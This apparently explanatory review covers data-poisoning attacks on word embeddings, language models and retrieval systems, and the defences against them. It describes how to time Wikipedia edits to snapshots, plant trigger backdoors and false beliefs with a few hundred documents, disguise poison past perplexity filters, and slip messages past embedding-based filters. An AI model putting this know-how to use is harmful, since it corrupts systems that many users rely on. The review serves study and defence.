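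For example, suppose there are a thousand gardening words, including "tulip", and a thousand phone words. The matrix entries are 0.1 for words in the same group and 0 for words in different groups. An attacker then changes the row and column for "tulip" so that its entries are 0.1 with the phone words and 0 with the other gardening words.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of "tulip" with gardening words | 1 | 0 |
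| Cosine of "tulip" with phone words | 0 | 1 |
| Eigenvalue of the gardening mode | 100 | 99.9 |
| Eigenvalue of the phone mode | 100 | 100.1 |

"Tulip" has moved from one group to the other, and the remaining 1,999 words have kept exactly the same vectors. A real attacker wouldn't have to change a thousand entries. To first order, raising the entries for 100 phone words from 0 to 1 would give "tulip" the same coordinate on the phone mode, although the word would also keep its old coordinate on the gardening mode.

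This explanation is an inference from the formulas, since none of these studies tracked the modes while someone poisoned the corpus. But it fits the finding that deleting and adding text both had little effect on overall accuracy, which depends mostly on words the attacker didn't target.

It also helps explain why writing two words side by side did so little against SGNS. That method directly raises only the target's entry in the source word's row, and the other entries matter more. For the same reason, deleting the links between paired words usually had little effect in Chiang and colleagues' experiments.

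GloVe's analogies might survive less well, because its vectors also reflect first-order proximity. None of the removal experiments used GloVe.

Compression also protects less against an attacker than against random noise. Noise spreads over all the modes, and a short vector discards most of them. The attacker's search tends to select words that already appear near the target, so much of the change probably falls on modes that the embedding keeps.

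### Is there a guarantee against the worst case?

In the removal experiments, the researchers deleted the counts that a person would expect to matter, such as those between months. They didn't search for the most damaging change of the same size, as an adversary would. An adversary who wanted to break up the circle of months could also target "ski", "beach" and other seasonal words. In the winter-word example, deleting the links between 100 words instead of 12 would turn the mode by about 0.22 radians and reduce those words' coordinate by about two thirds.

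Two general theorems limit the damage to a mode, even if an adversary chooses the changes. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue can shift by more than the spectral norm of the change to the matrix (the most the change can stretch any vector of length 1). The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far an eigenvector can turn, to roughly that norm divided by the gap between the mode's eigenvalue and the others. Korchinski and colleagues use the first theorem, and Karkada and colleagues appeal to both.

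For the twelve winter words, the size of the change is 23.1 and the gap is nearly 100, so the mode can turn by at most about 0.24 radians, which is more than ten times the actual turn. This limit applies to the mode as a whole and doesn't guarantee that any individual word keeps its entry in the eigenvector. Each entry is only 0.032, so erasing one turns the mode by only about 0.032 radians, well below the limit.

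Karkada and colleagues show that changing a fixed number of entries has no effect on the strongest modes in the limit of infinitely many seasonal words. They don't say how many sentences an attacker would need to add to a corpus of a given size. Their theory also describes trained word2vec vectors only approximately.

Neither paper gives a worst-case bound on how far one word can move in a trained embedding, or on its neighbour rank. Such a bound would require a limit on how much an attacker can change the word's own row with a given amount of text. An invented word has no existing text to offset the change, so the only limit on each entry is the range from −2 to 2.

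## Could the added text get into a real corpus, and could it be caught?

Without a guaranteed limit on how far an attack can move a word's vector, a defender has to keep the attack text out of the corpus or find it there. A real attacker would have to get hundreds of odd-looking lines past volunteer editors, web crawlers and filters, which Schuster and colleagues did not have to do in their experiments.

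### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so added text rarely lasts. But people who train on Wikipedia download a snapshot, which permanently keeps whatever each article contained when it was copied. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how accurately an attacker could time an edit to that moment.

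At the time, a snapshot of the English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, and each copied its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a steady speed. An article copied five hours into one snapshot would therefore be due about five hours into the next:

next copy time ≈ start of next snapshot + (last copy time − start of last snapshot)

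The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes when each snapshot starts but not when each article is copied. Anyone can estimate an article's copy time in the last snapshot by checking which edits were included and which came too late. Most predictions of copy times were accurate to within about 30 minutes, though the copy times used to check them were uncertain by roughly another 30 minutes.

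Carlini and colleagues also measured how quickly editors undo edits, using 18 months of edit history. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From the two measurements, they estimated that if an attacker made one well-timed attempt per article, 6.5% of the malicious edits would still be in place when the snapshot program copied the article. Of the Wikipedias in 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the median estimate was 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so their copy times are easier to predict.

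Carlini and colleagues based the 6.5% on the copy time least favourable to an attacker within the range of uncertainty, so the estimate is conservative about timing. They did not account for blocked accounts or limits on how fast people can edit, which would probably stop anyone from poisoning that share of Wikipedia. They made no edits themselves.

Moving one word takes far less text. With the smaller safety margin, the successful résumé attacks used 211 sequences on average. If each edit contained ten sequences and 6.5% of edits survived, the attacker would need about 325 edits. The survival rate might be lower for blocks of unrelated words, which are easy to spot. Because the reversion times come only from edits that someone caught and undid, the rate would be higher for normal-looking text.

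### Expired domains, comments and tweets

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If the owner of a domain name lets it lapse, someone else can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each of which contains hundreds of millions of images. They bought several domains from each of ten datasets and, over six months, recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

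The captions are part of the list, so this attack can't change any words. It would threaten a word embedding only if the text corpus were also a list of links. In a related attack, someone could buy a lapsed website before a crawler next visits it.

An attacker can also post comments on other people's web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attempt to plant a comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching a finished training corpus. Only 7.2% of ordinary comments captured by a crawler survived filtering, and adversarial comments survived at about the same rate.

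At a success rate of 0.13%, it would take about 160,000 attempts to get 211 comments into a corpus and nearly a million to get 1,250 in. According to the paper, automated commenting could reach the volumes needed for attacks on language models. Strings of unrelated words might get in less often than the paper's comments did, but putting several sequences in each comment would reduce the number of attempts.

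On Twitter, an attacker doesn't have to worry about timing or editors. But the tweets in the company-name experiment came from a public stream that carried roughly 1% of all tweets, so an attacker would have had to post about 250,000 tweets to get 2,500 sequences into it.

### What dataset maintainers have changed

Six of the image datasets now publish a checksum for each image, and Carlini and colleagues updated the most popular download tool so that it can verify them. But the check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly.

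One proposed defense for Wikipedia is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so an edit made at a random time would miss the snapshot in about 90% of cases. The other proposal is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections by trusted editors. This would catch about 90% of the edits that editors eventually undo, compared with 50% with a five-minute delay. Neither defense would help much with articles that few people watch.

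Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026, it dropped the mid-month snapshot, which halves the number of snapshots an attacker can target, and released a new export system (Wikimedia, 2026). The file of current articles, probably the most convenient for training an embedding, still comes from the old system. A search found no sign that Wikimedia now copies articles in random order.

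Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* describes the checksums that come with the new exports, but these can't reveal a bad edit that was already in an article when it was exported.

Wikimedia publishes the edit history, so people who train on Wikipedia could add a delay themselves by using the latest version of each article that had stood for at least a week. They could also use the revert-risk scores from Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which estimate how likely editors are to undo an edit. In the service's own example, someone with 1,632 previous edits simplified a table cell in the article on the 2024 Olympics, and the edit has a score of 72%. If that edit was as harmless as it looks, a strict cut-off would discard good text. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* warns that the signals are not judgements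 of good and bad edits.

### Has anyone done this?

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched two image datasets for domains that had changed owners and served different images. The only one they found belonged to a domain reseller and showed advertisements.

People have since tried openly to poison language models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. It was too early to tell how many owners would take part or whether the companies would filter the code out.

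AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, which has 46,000 followers. It also reports that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a claim from a page it has just retrieved, so this doesn't show that planted text changed a trained model. None of these cases involved word embeddings.

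### Watching for sudden changes in word counts

A defender could compare each word's frequency with that in an older corpus and investigate any sharp rise. Schuster and colleagues argue that this wouldn't catch their attack. New words often appear suddenly in real text, so an invented word wouldn't stand out, and the attack adds only a few copies of each surrounding word. It adds more copies of the target word, but that word's count rose by at most 13% in the résumé experiment and 3% in the translation experiment.

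The number of times the source and target words appear side by side is a better warning sign, since an attack can raise it from zero to several hundred. But an attacker can avoid raising it by using only sequences that surround the source word with the target's usual neighbours. Against GloVe, such attacks worked nearly as well as those that also placed the two words side by side.

Frequency monitoring may work better for established source words than Schuster and colleagues suggest. When they hid company names, they limited the added text to a fraction of the word's existing count. They set no such limit in the test of 100 random pairs, where the added text could have multiplied the counts of the rarer source words. An attacker could avoid such a jump only by using less text or spreading it over a longer period.

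### Filtering out unlikely sentences

The attack sequences are strings of words that no one would normally write, so a language model should find them surprising. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity. For a sequence of n words, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives each word after seeing the words before it. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The filter deletes every sentence above a chosen threshold.

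Schuster and colleagues tested this filter on tweets using GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. It removed 80% of the attack sequences, along with 20% of the real tweets. At those rates, a corpus of 45 million tweets with 2,500 attack sequences would lose 9 million real tweets and 2,000 attack sequences. A person checking the deleted text would find one attack sequence for every 4,500 real tweets. The filter might do better on Wikipedia, because tweets are full of slang and fragments that a language model also rates as improbable.

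They then tested a much harsher filter that deleted the half of the corpus with the highest perplexity. They trained SGNS embeddings on a sample of 2 million tweets, and the attacker wanted invented words to become the nearest neighbours of 20 target words. One version of the attack used plain text, while others made the text look more like ordinary writing. The table compares the plain text with the most successful disguise.

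| | Plain attack text | Disguised attack text |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the attack | 41 | 81 |
| Median rank without the filter | 1 | 1 |
| Median rank after the filter deleted half the corpus | no vector | 2 |
| Average cosine similarity, without and with the filter | 0.80 → 0.21 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| Real text a defender must delete to remove 80% of the attack | 20% | 70% |

The filter stopped most of the plain attacks. After filtering, more than half of the invented words appeared fewer than five times, so the training program gave them no vector. The disguised text needed about twice as many sequences, but most of it passed the filter. Two other disguises did worse, with median ranks of 56 and 670 after filtering.

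This is strong evidence against relying on GPT-2's perplexity scores, but it comes from one small corpus and only invented words. Manipulating an established word would require more added text, which might make it easier for a filter to detect.

### Do better language models help the filter or the attacker?

A newer language model should be better at telling a list of words from a sentence, but it can also write poisoned text that reads well. Results from other kinds of poisoning suggest that the second effect matters more. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) tested perplexity as a way to find poisoned training examples, which were often not fluent. Checking the 9% of examples with the highest perplexity found 18 of the 50 poisoned ones, about four times as many as a random check of the same size would find.

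When a language model writes the text, even that advantage can disappear. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) plants false documents, each partly written by GPT-4, in a collection that a language model searches. It reports that their perplexity was not significantly higher than that of clean documents. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8 and normal answers 14.1, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would have removed the normal answers first. A filter in *Thought-Transfer* (2026) that caught 15% of poisoned reasoning examples also removed 18% of clean ones, which is slightly worse than deleting examples at random.

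None of the attacks in these papers targeted word embeddings, where the added text has to produce particular co-occurrence counts as well as read naturally. In a normal sentence, grammatical words fill many of the positions around the source word, so fluent poison would probably need more text, as the disguised sequences did in 2020. Even so, stronger models probably help the attacker more than they help a filter that relies only on perplexity. Fluent text would also be harder for Wikipedia's editors to notice. Carlini and colleagues warn about edits that look valid to people and affect only what a machine learns.

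Defenders can still make better use of perplexity by scoring short passages separately, since an 11-word sequence hidden in a long article hardly changes the article's overall score. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found that scoring whole texts was ineffective and proposed comparing the parts of each text. This should help detect an odd passage in normal writing, but not a text that is fluent throughout.

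### Tracing the documents responsible

If a word has a suspicious new neighbour, Brunet and colleagues' influence functions could help find the documents responsible. McGovern used them to give biased articles less weight, and also lowered the score for instruments and weapons from 1.04 to 0.964 without reducing accuracy on analogies. Neither study tested the method on text that an attacker had added.

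The main difficulty is that the defender has to choose which association to trace before starting. McGovern's method needs a new calculation for each set of test words, and a vocabulary of 400,000 words contains about 80 billion pairs. Tracing is therefore more useful for investigating a known problem than for finding one. It may be unnecessary for an invented word, since a text search will find every document that contains it. Tracing would help more with an established word, whose thousands of genuine uses are mixed in with the attack text.

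### Raising the minimum word count

Training programs ignore words that occur fewer than a set number of times. The GPT-2 experiment shows that this can stop an attack on an invented word, but only because the filter had already removed most of the text. In the résumé experiment, a minimum of 300 would have excluded a word that appeared in 211 added sequences. The attacker could respond by adding more text.

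A high minimum would also exclude many real words. In the Twitter corpus, a minimum of 2,500 would leave only about 10,000 words and remove many of the new names that a recogniser needs the embedding for. A high minimum also would not protect established words.

Requiring a word to appear in text from a minimum number of websites or authors might work better. An attacker would then need to use many sites or accounts instead of posting repeatedly from one. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar rule for images, trusting a caption only if many websites pair it with the same image.

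### Comparing embeddings from different text

Schuster and colleagues tested only frequency monitoring and perplexity filtering against their attack. Comparing separately trained embeddings might also reveal it. For example, a defender could train on this month's snapshot of the corpus and an older one, then look for words whose neighbours have changed. Neighbours also change between ordinary training runs, so the defender should train several models on each snapshot. A jump from 192,000th to 2nd in a word's neighbour ranking would be obvious, but a move from 15th to 1st might not be.

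News and changing fashions also give words new neighbours, and an invented word has no earlier vector for comparison. If the attack text is already in both snapshots, comparing them won't reveal it. When the comparison does flag a word, the defender can search the text added between the snapshots for the cause.

Another version compares embeddings trained on separate parts of the same corpus. How the defender divides the text matters, because a random split would spread the attack evenly and every part would contain the same false association. Averaging over bootstrap samples has the same problem, since each sample would contain roughly the same share of attack text.

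Training a separate embedding on each source should work better. If an attacker poisoned only Wikipedia, an embedding trained on Common Crawl alone would keep the target word's original neighbours, so comparing it with the Wikipedia embedding would reveal the change. Mixing Wikipedia with an equal amount of Common Crawl gave little protection in Schuster and colleagues' test.

### Voting over many small embeddings

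Certified defences go further and guarantee that a limited amount of poison can't change an answer. In the voting version, a fixed rule assigns each document to one of several groups, for example by its title. The defender trains a separate embedding on each group, and the embeddings vote on a question such as whether "tulip" is among the ten nearest neighbours of "android". A poisoned document affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If "no" leads "yes" by m votes, an attacker has to poison at least m/2 documents to overturn the result.

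But the groups may have to be very small. The lead can't be larger than k, so protection against 1,250 documents with one attack sequence each would need more than 2,500 groups. A corpus of 1.5 billion words would then give each embedding about 600,000 words, or perhaps 30,000 sentences. Embeddings trained on Burdick and colleagues' samples of 100,000 sentences shared less than 3% of a word's neighbours on average. Embeddings trained on even less text would rarely give a word the same neighbours, so the vote could seldom confirm a genuine similarity.

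The defense looks more promising if the attacker can poison only a few articles. Suppose the attack text is in 22 articles, with about ten sequences in each. With 100 groups of 15 million words, the result would be safe as long as at least 73 of the original embeddings agreed. That may be achievable for common words, but a rare word might not appear often enough in each group to get a reliable vector.

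## Do the findings carry over to language models, search and safety tools?

The attack on co-occurrence counts matters today only where people still use vectors learned from such counts, or where newer systems learn something similar from the same text.

### Where static embeddings are still used

Static embeddings are still used in 2026 largely because they are small and fast. A transformer runs its whole network on every sentence, whereas a static encoder looks up one vector for each word or word fragment, averages them and rescales the result to length 1. In *StaRSE*, Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues (2026) built a static encoder for Russian that takes up 11.3 MiB and processes a sentence in 0.08 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The contextual encoder closest to it in quality took 1.43 milliseconds. On a Russian benchmark of search, classification and similar tasks, the static encoder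 scored 51.2 out of 100, about 2.6 points below that contextual encoder and 8 points above the next-best static encoder tested. Larger contextual encoders were much more accurate.

Many newer embedding tables don't come from co-occurrence counts, and Malashenko and colleagues describe several other ways to make them. WordLlama reuses the input table of a Llama language model. Model2Vec distils a table from an existing sentence encoder, so using the table doesn't require running the encoder. Another method runs a contextual model on many sentences that contain a word and averages the vectors it gives that word. Malashenko and colleagues' own encoder starts from the input table of a Russian BERT model, and training then moves the vectors of adjacent sentences in a document closer together.

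The counting attack doesn't reach a distilled table directly, because there is no count matrix to plan against. To change a Model2Vec table, an attacker would have to tamper with the larger model or with the finished file. The averaging method is more exposed. If a share p of the sentences containing a word comes from the attacker, the word's vector becomes

(1 − p) · (average over genuine sentences) + p · (average over planted sentences)

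For an invented word p is 1, and for a common word it is tiny, so invented words would keep their advantage over established ones. An attacker could also exploit training on neighbouring sentences by publishing documents that put the source word in one sentence and words that usually appear near the target in the next. Malashenko and colleagues keep only pairs of sentences with enough words in common, but two sentences with ten content words each need to share only two. These attacks are inferences from the training methods, and nobody seems to have tried them.

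Pereira Barata (2026), in *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?*, combined keyword search, a transformer encoder and two static models on five Dutch collections with 14,500 queries. The study chose the best weights on one set of queries and tested them on another, and did this 50 times. Both static models received zero weight every time, and forcing one into the mix made the results worse. If a search engine already runs a transformer, there is therefore little reason to add a static table that someone could poison, even though the table takes little compute.

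In computational social science, by contrast, researchers still train word2vec and GloVe on counts, and the attack applies in its original form. A study's exposure depends on its corpus. An attacker can post in a Reddit forum but can't add articles to the 1990s archive of the New York Times. Small corpora are also more exposed, because a few thousand documents contain little genuine text to outweigh the additions.

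### Do counts also shape language models?

A language model learns to predict the next token from the text before it, without a table of word co-occurrence counts, but its internal vectors still follow those counts surprisingly closely. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, a short prompt ending in the name of a month and recorded the model's internal vector there. The twelve vectors formed a circle in calendar order, as month vectors do in word embeddings. The vectors for years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, and those for US states varied smoothly across the map along their main directions.

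Their theory predicts these shapes from the counts. If the association between two words falls off exponentially with the distance between them in time, the vectors trace waves, and the wave with frequency kₙ has the size

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²) )

where σ measures how far the association reaches. The slowest waves are the largest, so plotting the vectors along their two strongest directions gives a simple loop or arc. In the word embeddings, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about them. Nobody intended this as an attack, but it shows a lot of text about one subject distorting a small part of an otherwise regular pattern.

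*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the account to categories. Nava and Wyart observe that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to co-occur more often. In their example of living things, each extra step in the hierarchy multiplies the fitted association by about 0.29. They therefore predict that the strongest patterns separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, and that weaker patterns separate narrower ones, such as birds and fish or flowers and trees.

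They found this order in word2vec-style vectors and in the output table of Gemma 2B, which holds one fixed vector for each token the model can produce. Across thousands of 15-word hierarchies, both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than they did with shuffled labels. The test left out words with several meanings, and the theory doesn't explain how a transformer's training produces the pattern.

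A possible explanation involves attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different words. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that average attention in real language models correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics.

This evidence is all correlational, because none of these papers added or removed text and retrained a language model to see whether its geometry changed. Other factors also affect the geometry. For example, Gemma 2 2B reads numbers digit by digit, so its vectors for 1735 and 1835 are similar because the years share their last two digits. An edit that moves a word in word2vec may well move the same word in a language model, but how far is unknown.

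### Poisoning a language model's training text

The direct evidence on poisoned language models is about the text they write, not the positions of their vectors. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then trained the models further on good answers and on people's preferences between answers, as developers do to turn a raw model into a chatbot.

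The attack most like moving a word was belief manipulation. The planted text was conversations in which an assistant always preferred one of two products, or always gave a false answer, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The attack covered 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and the test questions weren't in the planted text. After the later training, the models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. This attack needs no trigger phrase, so it affects anyone who asks about the subject.

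Another attack trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. It survived the later training, and in some models it worked on every prompt. It still had a clear effect when only 0.001% of the text, or a million tokens, was poisoned. Without the trigger, the output was indistinguishable from a clean model's. A third attack, which made models repeat their private instructions, also survived. A fourth had no measurable success after the later training.

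In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether more poisoned documents are needed to attack larger models. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more clean text, as developers normally do. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

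Schuster and colleagues added at most 13,750 words to move one word in an embedding. The language-model attack used roughly thirty times as much text, but that text was a smaller share of a much larger corpus.

The PMI formula gives a similar result for an invented word. If the clean corpus grows twentyfold while the attacker's text stays the same, the corpus total N and the context word's total sⱼ in Xᵢⱼ · N / (rᵢ · sⱼ) both grow about twentyfold and cancel out. The invented word's counts, Xᵢⱼ and rᵢ, come only from the attacker's text and don't change, so its PMI stays about the same. But for an established word, the genuine uses also multiply and dilute the planted ones.

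A trigger phrase resembles an invented word, since almost nobody else writes it. This may help explain why the number of documents needed stays constant, although a transformer doesn't compute PMI and Souly and colleagues don't offer this explanation. Planted opinions on a familiar subject, by contrast, would compete with a lot of genuine text. Souly and colleagues tested only triggers, so 250 documents may not be enough to change what a large model writes about a well-known brand of printer.

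*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* measures such a shift in preferences when the text is planted as public comments. The table shows how often the paper's smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred the name that the poison promoted, averaged over three pairs of competing names.

| Poison, share of tokens | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
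| None | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% |

Larger models initially picked up about as much of the bias as smaller ones but lost more of it later. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%. If that trend continued, later training would protect large models fairly well. However, Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and the persistence of planted beliefs in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three pairs of names provide little evidence for choosing between the two results.

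### Would general quality reveal the poison?

Poison that changes one answer could still leave a trace in a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They added conversations that ended in gibberish or in French, then compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

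Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C · εᵃ

Here ε is the share of the training text that is poisoned, and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as ε falls. Cutting ε to a tenth of its value cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1 and to a hundredth if a is 2.

The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training. The simplest theory instead predicts an exponent of 2, because a trained model sits near a minimum of the loss, where the loss is almost flat. A small dose of poison, ε, moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss rises with the square of that distance.

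Halder and colleagues suggest that rare examples are responsible. Suppose learning cuts off the influence of any example above some level τ. A low cut-off discards useful information from rare examples, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−β). A high cut-off lets the poison have more influence, with an error proportional to ε · τ^γ. The two errors balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). The error in the parameters is then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)), and the damage to its square, which gives

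a = 2β / (β + γ)

If β and γ are equal, a is 1. They prove this for a simplified regression model. For language models, they hypothesize that limited training time acts as the cut-off.

Their doses were larger than those in the attack studies, so applying the law to 250 documents means extrapolating a long way. Even with an exponent of 1, cutting the poison from 1% to 0.00016% would make the damage about 6,000 times smaller. A developer who checked only average perplexity would almost certainly miss it.

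### What carries over, and what doesn't

Language models and word embeddings both depend on public text that strangers can write. Poisoning can also affect both narrowly while leaving their average performance intact. Schuster and colleagues' name recognisers, for example, kept their usual scores even though they missed particular companies.

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models on up to 15,000 ordinary examples mixed with a few in which a prompt in African American English received a toxic reply. The models became more toxic when prompted in that dialect but changed comparatively little when given the same prompts in standard English, so a test in standard English alone would miss most of the harm.

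Poison can also work indirectly in both word embeddings and language models. Some of the articles that most affected the link between science and gender in GloVe contained none of the science or arts words being tested. In language models, *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted text can teach a model a secret response with no loss on standard benchmarks. The response never appears in the training data, so searching the data for it would find nothing.

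A large difference is that language models adjust a word's vector to its context. In a static embedding, the verb "may" pulls the vector for the month "May" away from the other months. Karkada and colleagues show that when a prompt makes the meaning clear, the arrangement of Gemma's month vectors becomes more circular from one layer to the next. A language model trained on many planted lists linking "tulip" to phones could similarly recover the flower meaning when a sentence mentions bulbs and soil. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have trained a language model on Schuster and colleagues' sequences.

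The training objective also matters. The string "phone zorbel app" can influence GloVe as much as a sentence can. A language model uses word order, so many such strings might mostly teach it to continue lists of unrelated nouns. The successful attacks on language models instead used text that demonstrated the unwanted behaviour, usually in a conversation.

People usually use an embedding without training it further, whereas developers train a language model further before releasing it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They didn't test whether their attacks survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The models in all these experiments are also small by the standards of 2026.

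### Poisoned search collections

Many search systems use a model to turn every document into a vector in advance, do the same for each query, and return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attack on such systems that leaves the model unchanged. The attacker adds documents to the collection, written so that their vectors are close to those of many queries.

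Geometry limits how many queries one document can serve. For n query vectors q₁ to qₙ of length 1, the best document vector d points towards their average, and its mean similarity to them equals the length of that average:

max over d of (1/n) · Σₖ cos(d, qₖ) = ‖ (q₁ + … + qₙ) / n ‖

If two queries are at right angles, a vector halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both. A planted document with that vector ranks first for both queries if the best genuine document for each scores 0.6. With 100 queries at right angles to one another, the highest mean similarity one document can reach is 0.1. Real queries overlap more than that. If the average cosine between pairs of queries is 0.2, one document can reach a mean similarity of about 0.45, however many queries there are. An attacker can do better by grouping similar queries and writing a document for each group.

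In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model reads retrieved documents and answers from them, so manipulating retrieval can also change the answer. *PoisonedRAG* targets chosen questions instead of large groups of questions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports a success rate above 90% for this attack with five malicious documents per question. Each document has to rank highly and cause the model to give the wrong answer. Repeating the question in the document is an easy way to make it rank highly.

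A larger collection gives little protection, because adding a million documents about other subjects doesn't change the similarity between a planted document and its query. Deleting the planted documents ends the attack, whereas a poisoned embedding has to be retrained. The résumé attack needed access to both the training text and the collection.

Perplexity filters do poorly against fluent planted documents. Combining vector search with keyword search may help more. Pereira Barata merges the two rankings with a standard formula, which for equal weights is

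score = 0.5 / (60 + keyword rank) + 0.5 / (60 + vector rank)

A planted document ranked 1st by vector similarity but 1,000th by keywords scores 0.0087. A genuine document ranked 5th on both lists scores 0.0154, and any document in the top 55 on both would also outrank the planted one. Combining the two rankings should therefore work against strange text that is relevant only by the encoder's measure. It should do little against a document that repeats the question, since that document also matches the keywords. The Dutch experiments measured ordinary search quality, so this protection is an inference from the formula.

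### Filters, duplicates, redaction and data screening

Some safety tools also treat closeness between vectors as closeness in meaning. The table separates attacks that researchers have carried out from those that only seem possible.

| Use | What an attacker needs to control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | The wording of a message | Demonstrated on classifiers for reviews and news |
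| Content filter | Text from which the filter's vectors come | Inferred |
| Duplicate removal | A document that the system processes before the one to be removed | Inferred |
| Redaction of names | Text that mentions a particular name | Demonstrated for recognising company names in tweets; inferred for redaction |
| Screening of training data | The wording of a document, ideally with access to the encoder | Inferred |

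A content filter might compare each message with examples of known abuse. If a message repeats a ten-word example but replaces the slur with newer slang, the filter still matches it to the example when the two terms have nearly the same vector. An attacker could poison the training text so that the slang's vector is at a right angle to the slur's.

If the encoder averages ten word vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, replacing the slur with slang would lower the similarity between the message and the example only to 0.9. But some encoders give rare words longer vectors. If the vectors for the slang and the slur are three times as long as the others, the similarity falls to 0.5, and the message could easily get through. The same method might make a harmless term look abusive, much as Schuster and colleagues made an invented word look like a company.

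Duplicate removal can fail without any poisoning. Malashenko and colleagues note that a static encoder that averages its vectors can't represent word order. "The drug is safe for adults but not for children" and "the drug is safe for children but not for adults" contain the same words, so their similarity is exactly 1. A system that kept only the first copy would discard whichever sentence arrived second. An attacker could exploit this by publishing the false version first, though a well-designed system would check the wording before deleting anything.

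Removing duplicates could also weaken the original attack on embeddings. The simplest attack on GloVe repeats the same two-word line, so deleting identical lines would leave only one copy. Deduplication would do less against sequences that surround the source word with varied neighbours.

The successful experiment closest to redaction hid company names in tweets. A redaction tool that relied on similar vectors could miss a person's name in the same way. The Italian court experiment tested redaction directly, but its results don't show that the attack worked. An attacker should need less text to move the vector of a name with few genuine mentions than that of a famous one, although a recogniser may still identify the name from the surrounding sentence.

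Developers can also use embeddings to screen training data, keeping documents that resemble trusted text and dropping those that resemble known harmful text. An attacker could try to write poisoned documents that pass this screen. Zhang and colleagues argue that their planted conversations about products and facts would pass most common filters because they are in normal English. They didn't test this, and the filters they had in mind use rules or measure toxicity rather than compare embeddings.

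Averaging makes it easy to hide a short passage in a long document. Suppose 5% of a document is harmful, and the vectors for its harmful and harmless parts have equal length and are at right angles. The whole document then has a similarity of 0.999 to the harmless part and only 0.05 to the harmful part. Scoring each passage separately would expose the harmful one, but it would require many more comparisons and probably produce more false alarms.
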